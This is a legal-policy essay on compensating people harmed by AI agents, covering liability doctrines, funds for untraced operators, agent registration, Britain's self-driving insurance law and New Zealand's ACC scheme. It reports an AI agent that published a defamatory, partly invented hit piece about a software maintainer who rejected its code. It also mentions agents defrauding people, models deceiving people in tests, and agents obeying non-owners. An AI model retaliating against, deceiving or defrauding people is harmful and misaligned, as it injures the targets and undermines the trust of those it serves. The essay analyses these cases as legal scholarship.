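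Ramakrishnan accepts that vicarious liability would largely close these gaps but still opposes it. If an agent buying supplies for a party defrauds someone in an unrelated conversation, the fraud is probably outside the scope of its task. Once users can download a model and run it themselves, the model no longer acts for its developer, any more than a young man acts for the charity that once trained him. Vicarious liability would also miss others who may deserve blame, such as a testing firm that did its job very badly.

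Basing a developer's vicarious liability on whether the model acted reasonably could also produce arbitrary results. Suppose a chatbot tells a user that a poisonous mushroom is safe to eat. If the model made up the answer, a court might call it negligent. If the model took the answer from a faulty database, it might have acted reasonably, and the developer would escape vicarious liability despite having supplied the database.

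These objections are weaker for fraud than for careless advice. A court deciding a fraud case doesn't have to ask how careful a reasonable model would have been. The limit on scope is consistent with parity, because it also protects the employers of humans.

Second, courts could create new duties of care that everyone owes. Ramakrishnan thinks this might work for detention, and some courts have hesitantly considered it. It would also treat victims of AIs and victims of humans equally, because someone locked in by a careless human could use the same rule.

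For fraud, Ramakrishnan finds general duties far too broad. A duty to avoid causing economic loss would overturn the rule in *Ultramares*. Even a narrower duty not to enable fraud would let victims sue a programming teacher whenever a former pupil used what they had learned to cheat people online. Emotional harm raises the same difficulty. A child whom a chatbot has drawn into sexual conversations should plausibly be able to sue for severe distress, but a general duty might also let adults sue a company for retiring a model they had grown attached to.

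Ramakrishnan's own proposal is the extended duty of care that could also help Hugging Face. It would apply specifically to AI developers, who would have to take reasonable care not to create and release agents that behave in ways that would be crimes or intentional torts in "a comparable human". The retired teacher would have to show that the agent's conduct amounted to fraud, that she reasonably relied on it, and that the developer had been careless. The malfunction doctrine could help her show the carelessness. Ramakrishnan leaves open whether victims who were unreasonably trusting should also have a claim.

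One argument for this duty is that leading developers have promised governments that they will guard against such behaviour, and governments may have held back from regulating partly because of those promises. This is a stretch, as Ramakrishnan partly concedes, because few victims will have relied on the promises. A better argument comes from *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners*, which New York's highest court decided in 2023. The court let a claim go ahead against an investment bank for carelessly supervising an employee who had defrauded an outsider, although the loss was purely economic. It stressed that the bank knew or should have known that this employee might commit fraud. Similarly, researchers have already seen advanced models deceive people in tests, and developers make their agents rather than just hiring them. But the bank allegedly had warnings about one particular man,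 and a developer could reply that findings about AI models in general are not a warning about its own.

The proposed duty would still not protect the teacher as fully as the law protects the victim of a dishonest human salesman, because a developer that had tested its model thoroughly would owe her nothing. But it can also give her a claim against the developer, whereas the salesman's victim ordinarily has no claim against whoever trained him. She would be best protected if the business were vicariously liable for the agent and the developer also owed her this duty.

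Public figures such as Starbuck would gain little from the new duty in a defamation case. The US Constitution requires them to prove actual malice, and state courts cannot replace that rule with a test of carelessness.

### "If committed by a human" in two state laws

Legislators have already used the comparison that Ramakrishnan's duty depends on. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Those risks include a model acting without meaningful human oversight in ways that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human". New York's RAISE Act, as originally enacted, also covered conduct that would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence "if committed by a human". With this wording, neither legislature had to decide whether a model can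 have a guilty mind.

Neither law gives victims a right to sue. Both rely on the state's attorney general for enforcement, and the penalties do not go to the people harmed. A victim with a negligence claim could still use a developer's published safety plan as evidence, especially if the developer had ignored it. But the plans cover only catastrophes, so a developer could follow its plan fully without testing whether its agent would cheat someone out of $40,000.

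## Harm by an AI agent whose operator cannot be found

In the cases so far, the victims could eventually name someone to blame, although Hugging Face had to wait about a week. When nobody can trace the operator (whoever set the agent running), even generous liability rules don't help, because the victim has no one to bring a claim against.

### What happened to Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free software library for drawing charts, as a volunteer. In February 2026 he rejected a code change from the account MJ Rathbun because the project requires a human who understands the code to stand behind each contribution. MJ Rathbun was an AI agent running on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run agents on their own computers. As Shambaugh recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the agent then researched him online and published an article that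 accused him of prejudice and insecurity and presented invented details as fact.

Shambaugh did not know who the operator was. Setting up an OpenClaw agent requires no registration, and no central company can switch such agents off. He published a rebuttal and asked the operator to contact him, anonymously if they preferred. The agent posted an apology, but the article stayed up. About a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw supported the agent.

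The technology news site Ars Technica then covered the story using quotations that an AI tool had invented and attributed to him. This time he knew whom to complain to. The site withdrew the article and admitted the error, and the reporter apologised.

Six days after the agent's article appeared, its operator came forward anonymously. The operator called the project a "social experiment" and denied having ordered the article or read it before publication. Shambaugh put the chance that the agent had acted without direction at 75%, partly because it had worked continuously for 59 hours. He gave a 20% chance that the operator had directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a human had posed as an agent. He asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its account on GitHub, where it had submitted its code, became inactive. He received an explanation and what he considered a half-hearted apology,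 but he still did not know whom to name in a legal claim.

### If a person had written the article anonymously

A victim may have no one to sue because the operator is anonymous or abroad, or because several agents were involved and nobody can tell which of them caused the harm. These problems also arise with human wrongdoers.

In the United States, the target of an anonymous article can sue a "John Doe" and ask the court to order websites and internet providers to hand over account records. Courts usually want some evidence for the claim first, because the Constitution protects anonymous speech. English courts can make similar orders.

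The same procedure might have worked against MJ Rathbun's operator, who had switched between several companies' AI models so that no one company could see everything the agent did. A company that bills a customer usually knows something about them, so a court order might have revealed a name that Shambaugh could not find himself. An operator who runs a downloaded model on a home computer leaves fewer records.

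Even if Shambaugh had known the operator's name, his defamation claim would have been uncertain. Calling someone insecure is an opinion, which American defamation law generally doesn't penalise. He would also have had to show that the operator was at least careless. The operator's own account would have helped him show this, since the operator usually replied "you respond, dont ask me" when the agent reported comments on its work.

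The victim of an untraced agent is therefore not much worse off than the victim of an anonymous blogger. Both can use the same procedure, which will often cost more than the claim is worth. The larger difference is the number of victims. Shambaugh points out that one person with a hundred agents could attack thousands of people, each of whom would have to pay for their own search.

### How Britain pays victims of hit-and-run drivers

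The law does far more for people injured by untraced drivers. They have no ordinary tort claim because there is nobody to sue (New Law Journal). But since 1969 the Motor Insurers' Bureau (MIB), a non-profit body funded by motor insurers, has had an agreement with the British government to compensate them (MIB, *The Untraced Drivers' Agreement*, 1996).

Suppose a driver hits a cyclist, breaks her leg and drives off. Under the MIB's *Untraced Drivers Agreement* (2017), she sends a claim form and the MIB investigates at its own cost. It decides whether, on the balance of probabilities, the driver would have been liable if identified. If so, it pays what a court would have awarded, less a deduction if she was partly to blame. If she disagrees with the decision, she normally has six weeks to appeal to an independent arbitrator, a senior barrister.

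This is a form of parity, because it aims to leave the victim of an unknown driver no worse off than the victim of a known one. The driver must still have been at fault, so the cyclist gets nothing if she rode through a red light into the path of a careful driver.

In 2024 the MIB paid more than £400 million to over 34,000 victims of untraced and uninsured drivers, according to its *2024 Annual Report and Accounts*. By the end of the year a claim took 271 days to settle, down from 320 at the start. The levy on motor insurers for that year was about £507 million, according to a parliamentary answer in Parallel Parliament's *Motor Insurance*. Insurers pass this cost on to law-abiding motorists.

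The scheme covers only death, injury and property damage, and it sets strict limits on property claims. If the cyclist spends two nights in hospital and her uninsured £900 bicycle is beyond repair, she receives £500 for the bicycle, because the MIB deducts £400. If she is only bruised and nobody else is badly hurt, she receives nothing for it. The MIB also rejects claims from passengers who knew the car was stolen or uninsured.

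A copy of this scheme for AI agents would pay Shambaugh nothing, because it would cover injury and property damage but not damage to a reputation. Parity doesn't require a fund to cover reputational harm, since no comparable fund pays the victims of anonymous bloggers. Parity supports a fund most clearly when an untraced agent causes the kind of harm a hit-and-run driver does, for example when an unmarked delivery robot knocks someone down and leaves.

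### When the operator is abroad

Someone harmed by a person in another country has to find a court that will hear the case, establish which country's law applies, and enforce the judgment where the defendant has assets. Enforcement can fail even against a defendant whose name and address are known. American courts, for instance, refuse to enforce foreign libel judgments that don't meet American standards of free speech, unless the defendant would have been liable under American law.

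Motor accidents are again the exception. If a visiting French lorry injures a pedestrian in Britain, the MIB can handle the claim and recover the money from its French counterpart, so the pedestrian doesn't have to sue anyone in France. This arrangement, the Green Card system, covers 47 countries.

Nothing similar exists for AI. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely implicated him in a bribery scandal. The claim never went ahead, but it raised difficult questions about jurisdiction and which law applied. In another example, a company in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on an open American model, and the chatbot gives out false health information. A patient can sue the local company, but it is unsettled whether the American developer is also liable. If the company had offered the chatbot from abroad,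 the patient might have had no local defendant.

Tran looks for solutions in schemes for vaccine injuries, nuclear accidents, financial crises and environmental damage. The features that might carry over are strict liability, directing all claims to a single party, and compensation funds with many contributors. For smaller harms with identifiable victims, Tran sees a large role for private insurance, which can pay a victim without first settling which company in a long supply chain was at fault. But insurance markets are weak in some countries, and victims there might need a public or international scheme.

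Tran does not design an institution, because governments competing over AI are unlikely to agree on binding rules. It is also unclear who should pay. Governments can justify spending public money on vaccine injuries because vaccination benefits everyone, but that argument is harder to make for harm caused by a company's chatbot.

A more modest start could be for national funds to handle claims for one another, as in the Green Card system. But that system works because the participating countries already have motor insurance and a bureau to deal with claims. Countries would need equivalents for AI agents before they could link their schemes.

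### When several agents were involved

*How to Count AIs* describes a hypothetical user who lets an AI agent improve a slow internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself and works with agents based on other companies' models. Three months later the FBI calls, because the user's home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody recognises the one that approved the connection.

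Courts have dealt with similar cases involving people. In *Summers v. Tice*, a California case from 1948, two hunters carelessly fired in the same direction and a pellet hit a third man in the eye. He couldn't prove whose pellet it was, so the court held both hunters liable unless one could show that it wasn't his. This was fair because both had been careless. The same rule would be much harder to justify against five companies if four of their agents had done nothing wrong.

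But the contractor doesn't always need to know which agent was responsible. If one of the seventeen copies did the damage, it doesn't matter which, because they all worked for the same user. When several parties share the blame for one injury, English law generally lets the victim recover full compensation from any of them. Park Square Barristers give the example of a passenger injured mainly by an untraced driver, but whose own driver was 10% to blame. The passenger can claim the full amount from their own driver and that driver's insurer, so the MIB pays nothing.

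The victim therefore needs to trace the harm to at least one party at fault. That may be difficult when one agent divides a task among specialised agents from different companies, an arrangement that Srinivasan (2026) describes. Srinivasan wants lawmakers to require systems that trace each agent's part, before an accident forces courts to improvise.

A record of who owns each agent may still not be enough. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents in a laboratory, often trying to make them misbehave. Some agents followed instructions from people who were not their owners, and unsafe practices spread from one agent to another. A victim would need to know both who owned the agent and whose instructions it had followed.

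### What a fund for AI agents would need

A fund would first need a rule for when to pay. The MIB asks whether the untraced driver would have been liable, and witnesses or cameras can often show how the car was driven. But an AI agent's operator may have been careless in choosing its instructions or in failing to supervise it, which no witness can see. Shambaugh learned MJ Rathbun's instructions only because the operator chose to publish them.

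The fund would probably have to judge the agent's conduct as if a human had acted, much as the European experts' Finding 18 would judge the conduct of an organisation's own AI. Oddly, a victim might then receive compensation while the operator was unknown, but lose the claim if the operator turned up and proved they had been careful. The simplest way to avoid this is to hold known operators to the same test.

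The fund would also need a source of money. Because motor insurance is compulsory, the MIB can charge insurers and spread the cost among millions of motorists. Operators of AI agents have no general duty to insure. A government could charge the companies that sell access to AI models or rent out computing power, but people running free models on their own machines, who may also be the hardest operators to trace, would contribute nothing. Paying customers would then subsidise them, as insured motorists subsidise uninsured ones.

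Claimants would have to show that an AI was involved, which is harder than showing that a car was. Even after studying MJ Rathbun's activity and its operator's account, Shambaugh could not rule out a human impostor. He also cites a study estimating that humans posing as agents produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network meant for AI agents. A fund that paid for harm by any untraced wrongdoer online, human or AI, would not need this proof and would treat victims of both alike. But it would cost far more, because it would have to cover ordinary internet fraud.

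To guard against false claims, the MIB can require claimants to report the accident to the police and produce documents, and it investigates suspicious cases. It describes one claim that had grown to about £4 million before surveillance and other evidence showed that the claimant's daily life didn't match the reported disabilities. The MIB's restriction on property claims also makes it harder for owners to blame a stranger for dents they made themselves.

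A dishonest claimant could have their own AI agent send their savings to a friend and then blame an unknown operator. A cautious fund would probably exclude purely financial losses, at least at first. That would exclude the timber supplier and the defrauded teacher even if nobody could trace the agents that harmed them.

### Number plates for AI agents

If more operators were traceable, fewer victims would need a fund. Shambaugh wants rules that tie agents to their owners and require online platforms to enforce that link. Legal scholars have proposed several versions of such rules. In a paper whose abstract is reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan tests five liability doctrines and finds that all of them fail when an agent has no identifiable developer or deployer. Rajagopalan proposes borrowing from the rules for ships, aircraft, drones and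 road vehicles by requiring agents to be registered and identifiable, with verified details, funds or insurance to back them, and records covering their whole time in operation. The authorities could also suspend them.

Werbach, in *Agents, Inc*, likewise proposes a registration framework, drawing on company registers and the codes that identify securities. *How to Count AIs* proposes "A-corps", companies that humans own and AIs run. Each would have a digital certificate, and an act without the certificate would not legally count as the company's. In May 2026, Argentina's government sent its Congress a bill for companies run entirely by AI agents (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, 2026).

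A certificate is most useful to people who can choose whether to deal with an agent, such as a supplier who can refuse an order that comes without one. But an agent doesn't need legal authority to publish an insulting article or break into a computer, and its victim can't ask for a certificate beforehand. *How to Count AIs* therefore concludes that voluntary adoption will not be enough.

Platforms could make registration harder to avoid. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, argue that organisations should admit only agents registered to an identified person or company. If GitHub had done this, MJ Rathbun would have had to be registered this way before submitting any code. However, an agent can evade such a rule by posing as a human. MJ Rathbun openly described itself as an AI, but a registration rule would give operators a reason to hide that their agents are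 AIs. GitHub might then have to check the identity of every human user.

That would be a serious loss of privacy, especially for people with good reasons to stay anonymous online. AI Frontiers describes a proposal that would limit the data collected and tie agents to humans without disclosing those humans' identities. Car number plates are a rough model, because a bystander sees the number but not the owner's name. But a victim can sue only if someone can reveal the name, so the law would have to specify who may do that and on what evidence. The identifier would also have to track agents as operators copy, split and merge them.

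Open models are harder to control. Someone who downloads one can remove any built-in identifier and run the agent without a company checking that it is registered. Rules would have to work through the services that agents use, such as websites, payment systems and rented computers, but an operator could look for services in countries without such rules.

Operators can also register under false names. Under MIB guidance, a driver who gave false details counts as untraced, so the victim can still claim. Britain has required number plates for more than a century, yet the MIB received 14,712 new hit-and-run claims in 2024. Even if operators had to register, many victims of AI agents would probably still have no defendant and would need a fund.

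## Compulsory insurance for self-driving vehicles in Britain

In Britain, someone injured by a car that is driving itself can claim from the car's insurer without proving that anyone was careless. The *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* created this rule, which has been in force since April 2021.

Ordinary motor insurance covers a driver's liability to other people, which is little use if no human was driving. The legal scholar James Goudkamp explains in *Automated Vehicle Liability and AI* that if Parliament had left victims to sue the manufacturer, they might have struggled to find out which company in a corporate group was responsible, or to enforce a judgment abroad. Product liability claims in Britain are also expensive and seldom succeed.

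### When the insurer has to pay

Under section 2 of the Act, the insurer is liable if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself on a road or in another public place, and someone suffers damage as a result. An automated vehicle is one that the transport secretary has listed as able to drive itself safely in at least some circumstances. The section doesn't require fault, so it makes no difference how carefully the manufacturer designed the car.

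"Damage" means death, personal injury and damage to property. If the car swerves through a shop window, the insurer compensates the injured customers and pays for the window, but not for the car or the owner's laptop on the back seat. The limit for property damage is £1.2 million per accident, as in ordinary compulsory insurance, and there is no limit for injuries. The Act does not cover pure economic loss, so a café that loses a day's trade because the wreck blocks its street gets nothing, as would ordinarily happen if a careless human driver had caused the crash.

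If the victim was partly to blame, the court reduces her compensation. Courts normally do this by comparing the victim's carelessness with the defendant's, but an insurer has done nothing careless. The Act therefore treats the car's behaviour as the insurer's fault and applies the reduction that would be made in a claim against another person, whom it doesn't identify. Goudkamp suggests that this person may be an imaginary motorist who drove as the car did, in which case the Act would require a comparison between the victim and a human driver. Suppose a pedestrian with losses of £80,000 stepped into the road while looking at her phone. If a court would have deducted a quarter in a claim against that motorist, she receives £60,000.

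Goudkamp calls these provisions an embarrassment because they are so complex. Parliament could have dropped the reduction or based it only on how careless the victim was.

The person in charge of the car can claim too, whereas ordinary liability insurance doesn't cover a driver's own injuries. She loses this right if the accident was wholly due to her negligence in letting the car drive itself when she shouldn't have, for example if she switched on the system in thick fog when it was meant for clear motorways. Her passengers and anyone the car hits can still claim.

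Similar rules apply to software. Suppose the owner ignores an update that he knows is critical to the brakes, and the car hits a cyclist as a result. The cyclist had no control over the update, and the insurer must pay her in full. It can recover the money from the owner as far as the policy allows. If the owner was also hurt, the policy may exclude his claim. The same rules apply if the owner alters the software in a way the policy prohibits.

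### Payment first, blame afterwards

Under section 5, anyone else who is liable to the victim for the accident, such as the manufacturer or the driver of another car, is liable to the insurer to the same extent. The insurer can claim against them once it has agreed on a sum with the victim, or a court or arbitrator has fixed one. It has two years to do so.

For example, if a car hits a pedestrian because its software mistook her for a shadow, the insurer might pay her £80,000 for a badly broken leg. The insurer and the manufacturer may then argue for years over whether the software was defective, but she doesn't have to wait for the result. If the insurer recovers £90,000 from the manufacturer, excluding interest, it must pay her the extra £10,000.

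The insurer may also recover nothing. It can recover from the manufacturer only if the pedestrian could have, so it has to prove negligence or a defect. A car is plainly a product, but a company that supplied only the software could argue that English product liability law doesn't apply to it. If nobody was at fault and nothing was defective, the insurer bears the loss and spreads it across its policyholders through premiums.

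Goudkamp expects insurers to pursue other drivers more often than manufacturers, because the other driver's British insurer will pay if the claim succeeds. British motorists may then pay for the failures of a foreign carmaker. That would weaken the carmaker's incentive to prevent accidents, unless insurers charge noticeably more to cover the models that crash most.

### One pedestrian and three drivers

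Suppose a car hits a pedestrian who is crossing on a green signal, and her losses come to £80,000. If the driver was reading a text message, he was negligent, and his insurer pays her the full sum.

*Mansfield v. Weetabix*, which the Court of Appeal decided in the late 1990s, is the leading case on drivers who lose control because of an illness they didn't know they had. A lorry driver crashed into a shop because an undiagnosed condition had starved his brain of glucose. The court held that he wasn't negligent, since he didn't know he was unfit to drive and had no reason to know. The shop's owners therefore had no claim against him or his employer.

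The pedestrian would get nothing either. The driver's insurance covers only his liability, and he isn't liable. The Motor Insurers' Bureau (MIB) wouldn't compensate her, because the driver was insured and identified, and he wasn't at fault.

Finally, suppose the car was driving itself and its software failed in a way that reasonable testing would not have revealed. The insurer pays her £80,000, and she does not have to prove carelessness. She is as well off as the texting driver's victim and £80,000 better off than the ill driver's victim.

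Whether this exceeds parity depends on which human driver the vehicle is compared with. A person who drives into someone on a green signal is nearly always careless, so by that comparison the Act does little more than match what the victim would have received anyway. But a sudden failure that nobody could have prevented is more like the lorry driver's illness, and in that case the Act clearly exceeds parity.

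### Whether the difference is fair

Goudkamp thinks the difference is hard to justify, because luck determines which kind of car hits a pedestrian, and it would make more sense to consider how badly she needs the money. The background papers to the Act suggest to him that Parliament never noticed it was favouring one group of victims, though he also sees signs of a wish to reassure the public about self-driving cars. As these cars replace ordinary ones, fewer victims will fall into the less favoured group, but that will probably take decades.

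The difference is smaller in practice than in theory. Since motor insurance became compulsory in 1930, English judges have demanded so much care from drivers that liability for road accidents is close to strict. Even a learner has to drive as well as a competent motorist. Most people injured by a human driver's mistake can therefore already claim compensation.

The best argument for the Act is that exact parity would be expensive. A court would have to decide in each case whether the software's failure was more like a driver being careless or a driver blacking out, which would require the expert evidence that Parliament wanted to spare victims. Paying everyone overcompensates a few people, by the standard of parity, so that the rest don't have to litigate.

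This justifies paying the self-driving car's victim, but not leaving the ill driver's victim with nothing. Parliament could also make insurers pay for injuries that blameless drivers cause. The cost would depend on how far the change went. A rule limited to drivers who lose consciousness would rarely apply, but a general rule of strict liability would also cover children who run out in front of careful drivers, which happens often. The government considered a scheme for both kinds of vehicle in which injured people would claim from their own insurers, but rejected it as "too disruptive and costly at this stage".

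Bystanders may also be better off under the Act. A stranger who develops a psychiatric illness after watching a human driver kill someone usually has no claim, because English law generally requires a close tie of love and affection with the person killed. The Act contains no such condition. Goudkamp reads it as letting the stranger claim if the car was driving itself, although a court might be reluctant to accept that reading.

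In other respects the victim of a self-driving car is worse off. She has three years to claim for damaged property, while the normal limit is six. Section 2 makes a public body that is exempt from compulsory insurance liable for the cars it owns, but it makes nobody liable for a car whose owner has illegally failed to insure it. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025) reports that the government is still working with the MIB on a way to compensate victims of these uninsured cars.

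### What the victim still has to prove

The victim has to prove that the car was on the list, was driving itself, and at least partly caused the accident. She also has to prove her losses. The Act doesn't define what it means to cause an accident, so an insurer could argue that a car which braked perfectly didn't cause a collision with a child who ran into the road.

A car is driving itself if nobody is controlling it and nobody needs to monitor it. The same insurer covers both the car and the person in charge, so if that person was careless, it usually doesn't matter to an injured pedestrian whether the person or the car was driving. It does matter if the person was not careless, because the insurer then pays only if the car was driving itself. It also matters if the person in charge is claiming. In both situations the insurer can save money by arguing that a human was driving. The hardest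 cases will be those in which the car was handing over control at the time of the accident.

The car's records should usually settle the question. According to the Department for Transport, the international rules now in preparation will probably require a self-driving system to record when it starts and stops driving, when a person brakes or steers, and when it detects a collision. It would also have to store sensor data after a crash. But the manufacturer or operator will normally control this information, and the 2018 Act has no rules on keeping or sharing it.

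The Law Commission and its Scottish counterpart recommended a duty to give insurers the data they need to decide claims fairly. They also recommended that companies keep the data for 39 months, which covers the three years a victim has to sue plus three months to retrieve the data. In December 2025 the government was still considering how to implement both recommendations. The law firm Keoghs says in *Autonomous Vehicles Policy* that it is unclear who bears the burden of proof if data is missing or withheld. The European experts' finding 22 would have resolved that question in the victim's favour.

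A duty to disclose records only to insurers would leave the victim dependent on the insurer, her opponent, for evidence. If the insurer said a human was driving, she would have to ask a court to order disclosure of the records and perhaps pay someone to interpret them. It would be simpler to presume that a listed car was driving itself unless the insurer produces records showing otherwise.

### The 2024 Act and London's robotaxis

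The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds rules on safety and criminal responsibility but keeps the insurance scheme. According to the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024), the government will authorise vehicles that can drive themselves safely and legally, and each will have a company responsible for how it drives. A vehicle travelling with no responsible person on board also needs a licensed operator. Someone at the controls while the car drives itself cannot be prosecuted for how it drives. Special inspectors will investigate serious accidents without assigning blame.

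The most useful change for victims is that authorisation will replace the list, under a schedule to the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* that amends the 2018 Act. A vehicle will count as driving itself if it is travelling with an authorised self-driving feature engaged. A court would then only have to find out whether the feature was on, not whether anyone needed to watch the road. A public register will also name the company responsible for each vehicle, which should help insurers recover what they have paid.

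Most of this isn't in force yet. Since January 2026 the offence of tampering with a vehicle has covered its self-driving software, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force*. The rules on permits for driverless passenger services took effect in May. The Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026) gives late 2027 as the expected date for the rest. Until then, a company that wants to run a pilot without a safety driver must get its vehicles listed under the 2018 Act and insure them for liability under section 2.

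Uber and the British company Wayve launched London's first robotaxi service for paying passengers on 3 September 2026, using cars with ordinary private hire licences rather than driverless permits. Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that a licensed driver must therefore be ready to intervene and remains legally responsible throughout the journey. When the service began, no operator in London had completed even the first stage of the driverless permit process. The London Assembly's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) confirmed in October that Europe still had no fully driverless passenger service.

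The 2018 Act therefore probably doesn't apply to these cars, because a person has to monitor them. If the software suddenly steers one into a pedestrian and the driver has no time to react, the driver wasn't careless, and the pedestrian has no claim against him. She would have to show that a company was negligent or that the car was defective. Goudkamp criticises the Act for this gap, since a driver who can't prevent an accident protects the victim no better than having no driver at all. The pedestrian would have a better claim if the car had been part of a driverless pilot.

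### Why the model suits cars

Britain could impose this scheme on self-driving cars because it already had most of what the scheme needed. Every car can be traced through its registration number to a keeper and usually to an insurer. The police can stop an uninsured car and take it off the road. Motor insurance was already compulsory, so Parliament only had to extend what the policy covers.

The losses are also manageable. A car can be in only one place at a time, and most crashes injure a handful of people at most. The Act excludes financial losses, which might spread much further, and caps claims for property damage. Crashes are usually independent of one another, so an insurer with a million customers can predict its total claims fairly well.

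Insurers also have decades of records on what road injuries cost. A broken leg costs about the same whether a person or a computer was driving, so the main unknown is how often self-driving cars will crash. American robotaxis provide some evidence, although the London Assembly doubts that their safety record will carry over to London's streets. An insurer that misjudges the crash rate can correct its premiums the following year.

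Self-driving cars weaken one of these conditions, because a faulty update could reach every car of one model overnight and cause hundreds of crashes the next morning. The insurer would have a strong claim against the manufacturer, but it would need enough money to pay the victims first.

### Applying it to a software agent

If Parliament passed a similar law for AI agents, the accounts firm that sent the timber supplier's £20,000 to a stranger would have to be insured. The insurer would pay the supplier even though the firm had tested its agent carefully, and would then try to recover the money from the agent's developer. For this to work, the law would have to cover pure economic loss, which the 2018 Act does not.

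It would also need a clear test for when the agent was acting on its own. A self-driving feature is either on or off, and the car can record when it is switched. But at the accounts firm, an employee might approve a batch of payments in the morning, and the agent might change one account number in the afternoon. A good log would record both events, but insurers and firms would first have to agree on what counts as approval.

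The word "accident" could also be hard to apply. Goudkamp asks whether it covers a car programmed to hit a pedestrian if that is the only way to save its passengers. The same question would arise if an AI agent broke into a computer system because that was the quickest way to finish its task. The victim would not have expected the intrusion, but the agent would have carried it out deliberately, to the extent that software can act deliberately.

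Predicting the losses would be much harder. Thousands of firms may use agents built on the same model, so one flaw could misdirect payments at all of them on the same day. An insurer can't rely on the premiums of unaffected customers to pay the claims if nearly every customer is affected. A cap on each claim would help the insurer stay solvent, but some victims would not be fully compensated. Past claims are also a poor guide to future losses if developers replace their models every few months. Insurers might respond to these problems by charging very high premiums or refusing cover.

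Finally, someone would have to enforce the duty to insure. Police can stop an uninsured car, but nobody has a similar way to stop an uninsured agent running on a home computer. The duty would not have helped Scott Shambaugh, because MJ Rathbun's anonymous operator could have ignored it.

The model is more promising for businesses that are already regulated. English solicitors, for instance, must carry insurance against professional mistakes. Their regulator could require the policy to cover an AI agent's mistakes as fully as an employee's, whether or not the firm was careless. Clients and other victims would know whom to claim against, and the insurer would have reason to insist on precautions, such as a phone call before the agent pays money into a new account.

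## New Zealand's no-fault accident scheme

If a car hits a pedestrian in New Zealand, a public body called the Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC) pays for her treatment and replaces most of her lost wages, whether a person or the car itself was driving. In return, she gives up the right to sue for compensation. In Britain, she may have to find out whether the car was driving itself, because a different rule applies if it was.

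The scheme grew out of a 1967 royal commission chaired by the judge Owen Woodhouse, according to ACC's *Service Agreement 2025 2026*, and began in 1974.

### Who can claim and what they receive

The *Accident Compensation Act 2001* covers people injured by accident in New Zealand, including most visitors. It also covers residents injured abroad. An accident is usually a specific event in which an outside force acts on the body, such as a fall or a collision. Burns and swallowing something harmful also count. It rarely matters who or what set the force in motion. For example, the Act defines a motor vehicle injury as one suffered "because of the movement of a motor vehicle", without mentioning a driver.

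ACC pays for treatment and rehabilitation. A worker who can't do her job also receives 80% of her usual earnings after the first week, so someone who normally earns NZ$1,500 a week receives NZ$1,200. Since July 2026, the maximum for people who have received these payments for more than 26 weeks has been NZ$2,466.20 a week, according to Libatique's *ACC weekly compensation ceiling rises under new index review*. ACC also supports the families of people who die and pays lump sums for permanent impairment, but it doesn't compensate people for temporary pain.

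A pedestrian in New Zealand would be in the same position whether she was hit by the texting driver, the suddenly ill driver, or the self-driving car in the British example. This equal treatment is broader than Britain's because it includes the ill driver's victim. But the New Zealand pedestrian may receive less than the texting driver's victim would in Britain, where the victim can claim all her lost wages and some compensation for her pain.

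The scheme also helps victims who have nobody to sue. If an unmarked delivery robot knocks a man down and leaves, ACC pays him without anyone having to trace the operator. It pays him the same amount even if the maker tested the robot perfectly.

The scheme is still unfair to people disabled by illness rather than by accident. A builder who loses the use of his legs in a fall receives most of his wages for as long as he can't work. If a stroke causes the same disability, he usually has to rely on less generous welfare benefits.

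### How ACC decides claims and who pays for them

A doctor or other treatment provider can lodge the claim on the patient's behalf. ACC investigates at its own expense and must decide within 21 days whether the injury is covered, or within four months if it needs more information. For more complicated claims, including most claims for mental injury or injury caused by medical treatment, it has two months, which it can extend up to nine with the claimant's agreement. If ACC misses the deadline, the claimant automatically has cover.

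A claimant who disagrees with the decision can ask for a review and then appeal to the District Court. These disputes can be hard to resolve, for instance when it is unclear whether a bad back comes from a fall or from age. But nobody has to establish whether a driver was careless or why a neural network made a mistake.

ACC accepts more than two million claims a year, according to its *Injuries in New Zealand report released* (2026), in a country of just over five million people. HRD's *Injuries cost New Zealand economy $8.7 billion in 2025* reports that the 2025 claims came from 1.6 million people. That year ACC spent NZ$4.4 billion on treatment and rehabilitation and NZ$3.1 billion on weekly compensation for more than 160,000 people, according to the New Zealand National Party's *Turnaround Plan a win for injured New Zealanders*. The two amounts total about NZ$1,400 per resident.

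Most of the scheme's money comes from levies. Employers and the self-employed pay for injuries at work, and motorists pay for road injuries through vehicle licensing and petrol. Earners pay for their other injuries through a levy collected with income tax, and the government pays for people who don't earn.

Nobody may sue in a New Zealand court for damages arising "directly or indirectly" from an injury the scheme covers, even if the injured person never files a claim or isn't entitled to any payment. This bar doesn't apply to property damage.

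An injured person can still sue for exemplary damages, which are meant to punish outrageous conduct rather than to compensate the victim. New Zealand courts award them for negligence only if the defendant knowingly ran the risk, so a person harmed by an AI could again fail because no human knew what the system was about to do. This is a minor departure from parity, since ACC has already compensated the victim.

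### Where the law still requires a human

ACC covers mental injury that results from a physical injury, whatever caused it. Someone who develops post-traumatic stress after a robot breaks her arm is covered as she would be if a person had broken it. A worker can also claim for mental injury from a single shocking event at work, so a warehouse worker who watches a robot crush a colleague has the same claim as one who watches a forklift driver do it.

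Outside work, the scheme covers mental injury without physical injury only if it results from one of a list of crimes, most of them sexual. Under section 21, the injury must result from "an act performed by another person", which excludes injury caused by an AI acting on its own.

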